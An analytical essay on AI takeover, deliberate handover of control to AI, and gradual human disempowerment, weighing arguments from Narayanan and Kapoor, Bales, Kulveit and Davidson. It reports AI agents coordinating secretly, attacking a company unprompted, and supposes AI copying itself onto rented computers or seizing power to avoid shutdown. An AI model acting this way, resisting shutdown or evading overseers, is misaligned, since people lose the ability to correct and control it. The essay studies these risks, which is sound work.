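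Besides lacking this restraint itself, AI could remove it from firms. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who expects managers to say "jump" and up to millions of agents to ask "how high?" Farrell and Shalizi doubt it will be that simple, because much of what a bureaucracy does is settle conflicts between goals that nobody can measure on one scale, and officials at every level keep adjusting to one another as they do it. But if Ball is even partly right, a company of obedient agents would resemble Musk's strawberry picker more closely than any company does now. The danger would then be power concentration, with the agents doing exactly what a few people told them to.

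Firms also have money and licences to lose. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, describes how steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the cost of accidents. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay. The paper also gives the example of self-driving cars, where Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

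An agent has no licence to revoke and can't pay a fine. Governments can still act against it through its operator, if the operator can stop it. This would not help much if the agent had copied itself to computers rented under a false name. Even firms can escape the law when nobody can trace the harm to a product, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is one reason governments have been slow to regulate social media.

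Companies and AI agents also differ in speed. A large company usually needs meetings, budgets and contracts before it does anything new, which gives outsiders some time to react. OpenAI's agents were coordinating on their message board within a week. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will transform the economy over decades relies heavily on organisations being slow to adopt it. But in their newsletter in May 2026, they pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for them to do so. They were discussing people who misuse AI, and the same is true of an agent that attacks someone without instructions.

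AI agents need chips, electricity and a paid account, all of which people control. A company can own land, sue its critics and lobby a parliament openly, while an agent has to work through a person or deceive one. For now, a large company is far more powerful than any AI agent. Anyone who expects a takeover therefore has to explain how agents would get around these limits. The most likely explanation is that companies will give them more and more access because it is profitable.

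### The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people remained in control. They think power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, so they would rather stop AI systems from gaining much power than try to give good goals to systems that already have it. Their case does not depend on anyone's hidden motives.

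They consider catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement available today would settle whether it will happen.

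They answer the paperclip story with the example of a robot sent to the shop to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They worry more about inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press, and write that "our concern is simply about the current path of capitalism".

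The incidents of 2026 partly support this. The worst behaviour appeared during tests and training, and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. But the agents had already attacked another company by then, so testing was not the harmless first stage it is in the paperclip robot example. Such screening also depends on developers noticing the failures. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an ordinary engineering problem, and argue that developers have an advantage because they can look inside their systems. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk suggest that this advantage is still small.

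*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now calls the view that AI is normal technology correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they take that possibility seriously and have founded a research organisation that will measure progress towards it. They report that in their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Narayanan's condition makes the view a forecast that new evidence could overturn, so it cannot show that fear of takeover is a confusion.

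Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why the disagreement matters for policy. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in those companies. Releasing the models widely would spread power but make a dangerous system harder to contain. Someone who thought every AI danger came from owners and incentives would have little reason to hesitate over wide release, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is a real tension between the two policies.

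### Who gains from talk of takeover

The strategic version is the most popular of the three. O'Sullivan describes the prophecy of superintelligence as "a strategy for power". In his view, by warning of catastrophe, AI executives present themselves as the only people who can prevent it, and therefore as deserving vast investment and little interference. He argues that hypothetical disasters draw attention away from Amazon's warehouse workers, whose movements are directed by handheld devices, and from content moderators, who suffer psychological harm from viewing the material that AI filters learn to block.

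The charge that warnings of AI extinction are marketing became common in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans in roughly the next ten years at 10 per cent. Jones calls this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really calling their own work supremely important. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues more cautiously that such warnings can also serve as marketing.

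In 2017, Chiang considered whether companies were using fear of AI as a distraction and concluded that the fears were probably genuine. A company that wanted to distract people from its sale of their data would have good reason to warn about dangerous AI, yet Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg was complacent about it. Chiang did say in 2024 that companies benefit from blurring AI with science fiction, according to Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas*, but he was referring to fiction about a helpful robot butler.

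Coxon's case also counts against the view that the warnings are insincere, because quitting is an unlikely way to promote an employer's product. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction itself but values Coxon's warning as a sign of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking. Coxon's sincerity would not refute Serazio's claim, since a sincere warning can still impress investors.

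It is harder to establish whether the warnings help the companies. O'Sullivan writes that the role of humanity's guardian requires minimal regulation. But he also complains that a US executive order placed its most forceful duties on developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. Fear of future systems produced those duties, which fell on the same companies that were supposed to benefit from it. O'Sullivan could answer that the companies would still prefer these duties to strong labour laws. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence about lobbying and experiments on how takeover stories affect public concern.

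### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle its truth

Even if everyone who fears an AI takeover had learned that fear at a ruthless start-up, and every warning raised a share price, AI systems would still behave as their training had led them to. Alexander gives an example from psychiatry. A patient says that her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist decides that she must unconsciously hate them herself. The husband then turns out to be abusing the children. Even if the therapist had been right about the patient's feelings, that would not have shown what her husband was doing.

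The origin of a belief does matter when people rely on someone's word for it. If Hubinger would have given a figure of 10 per cent whether or not the danger was real, perhaps because most of his colleagues believe something similar, then the figure alone should persuade few people. This objection applies less to records of what AI agents did, especially when outside researchers have examined them.

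The same caution applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits when the public thinks of takeover as science fiction, so Zuckerberg's calm was no better as evidence than Musk's alarm. Critics of capitalism may be quick to see capitalism behind every fear, just as engineers may be quick to see an engineering problem. Alexander jokes that Chiang, a science fiction writer, is projecting when he accuses others of peddling science fiction. The joke is unfair to Chiang, and it explains his view by his psychology, as Chiang did with Silicon Valley's fears.

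## What human agency is and when giving up control is a loss

People hand control to others whenever they let surgeons operate, pilots fly or accountants file their taxes, and they are usually better off for it. Both the takeover account and the erosion account depend on the assumption that losing control to AI would leave people worse off, even if they stayed comfortable. Whether that is true depends on which kind of control they would lose.

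### Four things people mean by agency

Individual autonomy is a person's ability to run their own life by their own values, for example by choosing a job, a religion or a partner. Power to get results is their ability to bring about what they choose. A hiker lost in the mountains has plenty of autonomy but very little power to get home.

AI often increases people's power to get results. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Anthropic's Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never tried speedrunning the game, but after a couple of days of prompting he had a new world record, without the skill that such a record used to require.

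Collective control is people's joint influence over where their society goes, through elections, spending, strikes and argument. A well-off resident of a colony can live freely and still have no share in that influence. Finally, people can take control back if they have a realistic way to undo an arrangement. A board of directors may leave its chief executive alone for ten years and still be able to dismiss them.

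"Agency" can refer to any of these, so people easily misunderstand one another. Someone who says AI gives us more agency is usually thinking of results, while someone who fears AI will take it away is often thinking of collective control, so both could be right.

### Bales on AI power and human power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales disputes an assumption often made in arguments for the takeover account, that people would obviously have less power once AI systems had gained a great deal of it. He supposes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain power and don't care about human flourishing, and asks what would follow for people.

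Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power over someone is, roughly, the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. It isn't always bad. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but has the players' consent and works for their benefit. He calls illegitimate power over people "domination". Power to do things is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways.

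Dominating someone takes power away from them, but people can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. When a researcher cures cancer, the researcher gets rich and the patients get well, so all of them can do more than before. A simple argument for human disempowerment is that people will lose power if AI gains it, because one party's gain is always another's loss. This conclusion doesn't follow, because instrumental convergence is a claim about the power to do things, and the argument depends on a premise that is true only of domination.

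Bales offers two better arguments. The first is that AI systems might seek power over people as a means to their goals, to use human labour or to stop people from switching them off or building a rival. The second is that they might harm people without controlling them, by taking land, energy or money that people need, or by making the world harder to live in. The result could be any of three kinds of disempowerment.

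| Kind of disempowerment | What people lose | When AI power would probably cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | AI needs human labour or fears interference, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build good lives | AI with open-ended goals takes what people need or exploits their labour |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the course of civilisation | AI with large, long-term goals directs most resources |

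An AI system with short-term goals has little reason to seek power. But a trading system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might treat even slight human interference as a threat.

The argument about power over people also requires AI to have an intermediate level of ability. A weak system can't control people, and a vastly superior one would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between a "Goldilocks zone". This zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to control people may also be strong enough to ignore them. If it does exist, AI that improves gradually should pass through it.

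Force would also have to work better than trade. Countries often find it cheaper to buy from a neighbour than to invade, and an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from people with AI systems of their own. Trade can still give one side power over the other, but showing how takes a longer argument.

The argument about resources doesn't depend on people being useful or dangerous to an AI system. A system that wanted enough resources might take what people need anyway. People could also keep enough to live well and still lose most of their influence. In one of Bales's examples, humans continue to run Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way.

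Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how capable and ambitious AI will be, but he finds their assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. His analysis is most useful for showing that AI could become very powerful while people lost no power, or lost one kind and kept another.

### Low influence and permanent loss

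How much influence people have today is separate from how likely they are to lose it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a sequence of steps, each of which needs its own evidence: AI takes over important decisions, people gradually lose agency, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent.

Suppose AI runs one town's buses, waterworks and budget, and the council rarely intervenes. But the town employs engineers who regularly practise running the waterworks without AI, and it can cancel the AI contract at a month's notice. In a second town, officials still make most decisions themselves, but the last engineer who understands the pipes retires next year, and nobody is training a successor because the AI can do the job. People in the second town have more influence today but are more likely to lose it permanently, so counting who makes today's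 decisions would give a misleading picture of which town is in more danger.

A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that people who want to be able to take back control must not dismantle the institutions through which humans make decisions, but that keeping them is probably not enough. The greater risk is atrophy, in which an institution still exists but has lost the competence to do its job. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament with the legal right to overrule an AI system can't use that right well if none of its members can tell when the system is wrong.

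Not every kind of dependence is a loss of control, either. Another LessWrong essay, *types of handoff to ais*, points out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and that shareholders spend little time watching them. According to the essay, this probably doesn't amount to handing over control on trust, because employees have strong incentives not to destroy the company. Likewise, AI systems that did most of the work in an economy might be able to seize power if they all suddenly coordinated, but that alone wouldn't mean people were relying entirely on their goodwill.

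Comparing AI systems to employees is less reassuring when the systems are copies of one model. Employees want different things and would struggle to organise a secret revolt, but OpenAI's agents were coordinating within days.

### A patient, an heir, a cow and a population

When a patient takes the tablets a good doctor prescribes without reading the research behind them, it is hard to name anything important that she has lost. She gives up one decision and gains her health, which lets her do more of what she wants. Getting well is her own goal, and she can still refuse the treatment or see another doctor.

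An heir whose fortune is managed by an honest trustee has given up some control over it. The trustee invests the money better than the heir would, but can refuse to pay for a boat or a new business. Usually this loss is limited, because a court can remove a bad trustee and many trusts end when the heir reaches a certain age. Without the court and the end date, the heir would be much worse off even if every payment still arrived on time, because he would have reason to flatter the trustee and keep quiet about the trustee's mistakes.

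Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, call this problem domination. They understand freedom as not being at another's mercy. On Philip Pettit's view, which Bales discusses, a person with unchecked power over someone dominates them even if that power is never used. Robert Sparrow applies the idea to AI in *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master*. Bales agrees that AI systems would probably dominate people in this sense if the systems became capable and numerous enough and controlled crucial military and economic systems.

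A well-kept dairy cow has food, shelter and a vet, and may live more safely than a wild animal. People in her position could lose something she does not, because unlike her they have plans for society that a keeper could frustrate. In a poll that Koenfucius (2026) mentions in *Rule by AI*, a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-kept pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions.

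The cow's comfort also depends on the farmer's purposes, and he may send her to slaughter when she stops giving enough milk. In this way he differs from the basketball coach. Bales thinks power over others is still domination when the holder uses it for other ends and it happens to benefit them, although the benefits may outweigh the harm. The cow's contentment wouldn't prove that nothing was wrong either, since farmers breed animals to be docile. Bales notes that AI systems could similarly gain influence by shaping what people believe and prefer.

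The hardest case is a population ruled by a kind AI that it cannot remove. Everyone is healthy and rich and chooses their own work, friends and religion, so they may have more autonomy and more power to get results than anyone has today. They would lack collective control and any way to regain it, but because they would live well, their disempowerment would be relative, not absolute.

One reason to mind is that the ruler may not stay kind. If it had a 99 per cent chance of remaining kind through each decade, independently of the others, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of still being kind after a thousand years. If people could remove it once it turned unkind, they might lose only one bad decade instead of every decade that followed. A defender of the arrangement could answer that the decades are not independent. Bostrom expects capable systems to protect their goals from change,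 so an AI that was kind at the start might well stay that way. Nearly all of the risk would then fall at the start, when people would have to judge whether the AI was really kind and could not correct a mistake later.

The republican objection applies even if the AI is certain to stay kind, because people would still live well only by its permission. The strength of the objection depends on whether the AI could mistreat them if it chose to. Bales suggests that power over people is plausibly illegitimate if its holder could use it against their interests or without responding to them. An AI system that was unable to use its power in these ways would be more like a constitution than a master, although people can usually amend a constitution.

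Some readers will still find this a weak objection to a perfectly kind ruler. A voter in a country of a hundred million people has almost no influence over its government, and she might gladly give up her vote for a cure for her child's illness. That trade is reasonable if only she makes it, but less so if everyone does, because people use their combined votes to remove a government that fails them.

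### The dispute over handoverism

In November 2026 a public argument broke out over whether people should deliberately hand control to AI. Such a handover would differ from a takeover because nobody would seize control, and from a gradual loss of influence because people would have decided to do it.

According to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the clearest definition in the debate comes from an October essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He distinguishes "successionism", the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, from "handoverism". Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

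The writer Ruxandra Teslo brought handover to wider attention with *Handing over humanity* (11 November 2026). A person building AI at one of the big companies told her that he would prefer something other than permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He thought it much better than everyone dying.

Teslo found this view common. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity is supposed to have consented to it. She also doubts anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. She reads Alexander as favouring a version in which people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned would tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

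According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. Her estimate is rough because it comes from a few weeks of conversations in the city.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Mills noted that Dario Amodei had said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that his 2024 essay had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both publicly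 opposed giving up human agency. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, called support for handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. As Castro recounts, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that some tasks might also need limits, especially building new AI systems without enough human supervision. He accused rival executives of talking about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its reporting.

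In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), published on 5 December, the blogger Connor Williams argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. A day earlier, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had found that the disavowal matched everything else he knew Amodei had said in public.

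Part of this disagreement is about words. Williams defines handoverism as giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Mills wrote about giving up "some decision-making power", which Mowshowitz observes that anyone who uses a coding agent already does. Amodei's remark about safety-critical cases supports only the weaker claim. An economy in which AI systems decide who gets what is closer to Williams's definition, because distributing resources is one of the main things governments do, but Amodei described it as one possibility. His published remarks are therefore weak evidence that he wants AI to rule. Even if he is acting in good faith, a society could still give up control one task at a time.

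### The case for handing over control

Humans have governed themselves badly. For centuries governments permitted slavery, and most people who benefited from it saw nothing wrong with it. People today may be making equally serious moral mistakes without noticing. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought argues that AI systems capable of philosophical reflection would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe.

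Keeping humans in control can also lead to more deaths. Mills reports that supporters of handing control to AI point to self-driving cars. If human drivers killed 10,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill 1,000, keeping human drivers would mean 9,000 more deaths a year. Supporters would extend the argument to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at these things, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical.

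Human control might mean control by a dictator or the owners of a few companies rather than by everyone. An AI that served all of humanity could be a much better ruler than one that obeyed such people. The researcher Tom Davidson, who worries about power concentration, has said that handing decisions to aligned AI may be good.

Mowshowitz strongly dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, but he thinks every other plan he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that people stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

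Supporters of handover also answer the complaint that it would disenfranchise people. According to the Forethought essay, there is a real chance that digital minds will exist and be seriously disenfranchised if humans stay in charge, and these minds could greatly outnumber us. The essay calls giving AI systems basic political rights one of the most promising ways to hand over control.

If 80 billion AI systems voted alongside 8 billion people, humans would have about 9 per cent of the votes. Bales considers a similar case and accepts that, if such a society already existed and its AI systems had moral status, the result might be just. But that doesn't mean people should want this result while they are still deciding whether to create those systems.

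### The case for keeping control

Almost every argument for handing control to AI assumes that the AI is aligned, and nobody yet knows how to check this reliably. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods concerned models that people could still switch off. A lasting handover would require much stronger evidence, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

The argument from self-driving cars works for tasks where people agree on the aim and can measure the result. Everyone wants fewer deaths on the road, and a government can ban the cars if deaths increase. Governing also involves choosing aims, such as how much to spend on the old and how much on the young, and there is no measure like road deaths to show who chose correctly.

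A supporter of the Forethought essay could reply that reflective AI would make exactly these choices better. But an AI system doesn't need authority to give good moral advice. It could explain to a parliament why a law was gravely wrong, as abolitionists did. Handing over control would improve on this only when people rejected the advice. Sometimes they would be wrong to reject it, as slaveholders were, and an AI ruler could then prevent terrible harm. This is the most serious drawback of keeping humans in charge. Yet if the AI were wrong, the people's refusal would be their last protection.

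Handing over control also raises a problem of consent. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to replace humans with machines, and nobody would if they had the chance. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public. A referendum could in principle establish whether people alive today consent, but a permanent handover would also bind their descendants, who could neither vote on it nor reverse it.

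"There is no alternative" is a weak argument for handing over control, because it assumes that someone will build superintelligence. If building it would leave people with only bad choices, they have a strong reason not to build it.

Handing over control permanently cannot be undone, so people have good reason to wait for as long as there are serious doubts about what AI systems would do with control. Meanwhile they can delegate for a limited time, and they can always delegate more later. Waiting can do harm too, since patients may die for want of treatments that AI could have found. But such harms are mostly a reason to let AI design drugs and drive cars sooner, and people can do that and still keep the power to stop it. Competition could make that power hard to keep, even in a country that never decides to hand over control.

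## The argument that human influence could erode without any AI seeking power

A society could lose control of its own affairs without ever deciding to give it up, if firms and governments kept finding AI more useful than people. Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case that this could happen, and they build it from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
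2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and by doing the work and thinking that the systems need.
3. If AI does that work and thinking instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
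5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and perhaps not even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on how institutions behave once they stop needing people, not on what AI systems want. Many objections to the takeover account therefore don't apply to it, including doubts about whether power helps with most goals. Critics have instead challenged its claims about institutions.

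### Explicit and implicit control

Suppose a city council decides to save money by running its buses on worn brakes. Voters can throw the council out, and passengers can stop buying tickets. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of deliberate influence explicit control. Drivers can also refuse to take the buses out, and mechanics can tell a newspaper. This is implicit control, which people have because a system can't run without them. Nobody designed it as a safeguard, and it would disappear if software drove the buses and robots serviced them, even if no law changed and everyone could still vote.

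Implicit control also gives explicit control much of its force. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and military service has a practical reason to care when they vote against it. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The nearest examples are states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens without going broke. Some writers expect income from AI to have a similar effect, which they call the "intelligence curse". But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive even when a government doesn't need to tax its people's work. However, Norway still needs people to teach, police the streets and run the oil platforms, and no country has yet been able to function with almost no work from its people.

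### Losing influence over the economy, culture and the state

In the economy, firms that keep people in jobs that AI does better lose business to firms that use AI instead. Suppose a country's yearly output is 100 and workers receive 60 per cent of it, about the share in the United States. AI then raises output to 1,000, while the workers' share falls to 5 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
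| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 5% |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| All other income | 40 | 950 |

Wages fall only from 60 to 50, and workers may hardly notice if AI also makes the things they buy better. But the share of income they direct falls from 60% to 5%. Businesses that used to depend on pleasing workers now have much more to gain from pleasing whoever directs the other 950.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but steer a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't secure even basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment if people need something that AI can't produce more of, such as land. Suppose everyone spends a fifth of their income on land. Before the change, workers spend 12 out of a total of 20 and get 60 per cent of the land. Afterwards, they spend 10 out of 200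 and get 5 per cent. Their wages have fallen by only a sixth, but they have lost eleven-twelfths of their land, which they need for homes and food. Cheap energy and better farming might let them manage with less land, so absolute disempowerment isn't inevitable.

Culture means the stories, habits and beliefs that people make and pass on. The need to survive has always limited how harmful a culture could become, because a sect whose members refused to eat or work would soon die out. If AI kept the farms and factories running, a society could adopt ruinous beliefs and still grow richer. AI systems might also write most of what people read and keep many of them company. A harmful culture could develop without anyone planning it, because the beliefs that spread most easily would become common whether or not they were good for anyone.

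States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they can't mistreat everyone for long. AI could take over much of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Officials might come to see human decisions as slow and a security risk. Citizens would still vote, but the people they elected would decide less and less. A revolt would also be harder to win against automated police and soldiers, because nobody could persuade them to change sides.

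| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably, but their spending has little effect on what the economy produces | People can't afford food or housing |
| Culture | People enjoy stories and ideas that they had little part in making | Widespread beliefs lead people to harm themselves or accept neglect |
| State | Public services are good, but citizens barely influence decisions | The state ignores people's basic needs, and they can't resist |

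### How one loss leads to another

People who worry about falling wages will probably suggest that the government tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden onto the state. People who once had both wages and votes would now depend on their votes for their income too. The companies making the profits could spend some of them on lobbying against the tax and turning the public against it.

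A free press and an active public might not keep the state responsive, because by then AI might be producing most of the news and argument that the public relies on. Kulveit has compared such proposed solutions to a shell game, because the hard part of the problem is always somewhere else.

Tom Davidson, who worries about power concentration, asks why the links between these systems wouldn't help keep them all working well, since they start out that way. A responsive government could protect incomes, and people with good incomes could pay for honest journalism. This is a good objection to the claim that failures reinforce one another, because links can spread improvements as well as failures. To predict decline, Kulveit and colleagues need something that pushes all the systems in that direction, and they propose the replacement of human work. If people can lose their jobs and keep their influence,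 the links might well work in their favour.

### Who directs the other 950

Davidson thinks some people would keep their influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, he accepts that people may stop earning wages. But if AI systems aren't paid, all 950 goes to the human owners of companies, land and computers, and well-behaved AI could invest it for them.

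AI systems might be allowed to earn wages, but Davidson expects those wages to be low, because anyone can make more AI workers by building more computers. Even if the wages were high, governments could tax them. Suppose that, out of a total income of 1,000, people received 50 in wages, human owners received 450 and AI systems received 500. A 50 per cent tax on the AI systems' income would give people another 250, bringing their total to 750.

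Davidson objects to the claim that people lose influence when systems stop needing their work. He thinks ownership and taxation are forms of explicit control that could survive the loss of implicit control, though he grants that the income might go to very few people. The main question is therefore who decides how to use the money.

| What happens to the 950 | Result |
|---|---|
| A few human owners receive it and decide how to use it | Power concentration |
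| Most people receive a share, through investments or taxes that they still control | Most people keep their influence |
| Humans own it on paper, but firms and agencies run by AI decide how to use it | Gradual disempowerment, which affects the owners too |

The paper's strongest conclusion, that humanity as a whole loses control, depends on the last of these outcomes. In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit gives several reasons to expect that outcome. One, which he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is that it is hard to spread investments across a radically changing economy, because much of the new wealth may come from companies that ordinary investors don't own. Kulveit also argues that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson replies that this is already true. Another commenter, writing on Kulveit's behalf, answers that someone who can still work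 can survive losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

One of Kulveit's replies is that people can own something in name only. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. Those kings had a good deal of say over taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has no say and can't spend it. Similarly, a shareholder might receive annual statements showing an enormous fortune but have no practical way to change what the company does.

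Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by a series of sensible surrenders. The commenter also suggests that some aristocrats were sincerely persuaded to share power by reading commoners, who were the best writers of the age. AI systems that wrote better than people might persuade them in a similar way. But if writing very engaging prose takes only a little computing power, people who want to stay in charge could pay for equally good arguments on their own side.

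Machine-learning researcher David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gives a less violent example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections. They could see what was happening, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to others. The example shows that owning nearly everything in an old economy doesn't guarantee a large share of the new one, but the factory owners who overtook the aristocrats were also human, so it doesn't show that humans in general could lose out.

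Restrictions on investing raise the same difficulty. The commenter who answered for Kulveit noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Such rules would presumably also stop most AI systems from investing, so they favour rich people over other people. Overall, Davidson's point about ownership seems to seriously weaken the claim that everyone would lose control through the economy alone, though it gives little reassurance about the workers with 5 per cent.

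### Whether consumers and leaders would stay in charge

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. If people still have most of the money, they decide which films, news and companions sell, even if AI makes all of them. Some people will fall for addictive products, as they already do. But others will see them doing badly and copy the people who are flourishing.

Kulveit replies that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when "culture is what the consumers are made of". Whoever produces most of the culture therefore shapes what people want to buy. He says, for example, that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter, including what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture, and that Musk has remained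 very productive.

Ownership is less reassuring here than Davidson suggests. The owner of a company that makes addictive videos wants people to watch them, and has no particular wish to shape viewers' beliefs. If a hundred such owners compete for attention, they may produce a culture that none of them chose. Still, people have restricted cigarettes and gambling, which also sell well and do harm. Davidson's objection therefore weakens, but does not refute, the claim that culture would drift once AI produced it.

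Davidson objects that a few people would still be in charge of the state. He imagines the dozens of people who run the American and Chinese governments and the top AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small ought to be able to agree on a way to stop it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which would give them a reason to keep their promises. This objection targets the last of the six claims, that drifting institutions would eventually disempower humanity as a whole. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

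Kulveit thinks this misdescribes how large organisations work. In his view, the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than they control it. A chief executive who refuses to pursue growth, for example, may soon be replaced. Leaders can also knowingly make bad bargains. One might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar terms.

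These replies explain how leaders could be constrained, but not quite how they could all lose control. When a board dismisses a chief executive, people are still in control, because the board and the shareholders who elect it are made up of people. Kulveit's case requires a point at which AI systems act for the organisation and no human can redirect them. A company might reach that point by accident if its directors approved whatever their AI advisers proposed for so long that they no longer understood the alternatives.

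### Greenblatt and the value of a faithful adviser

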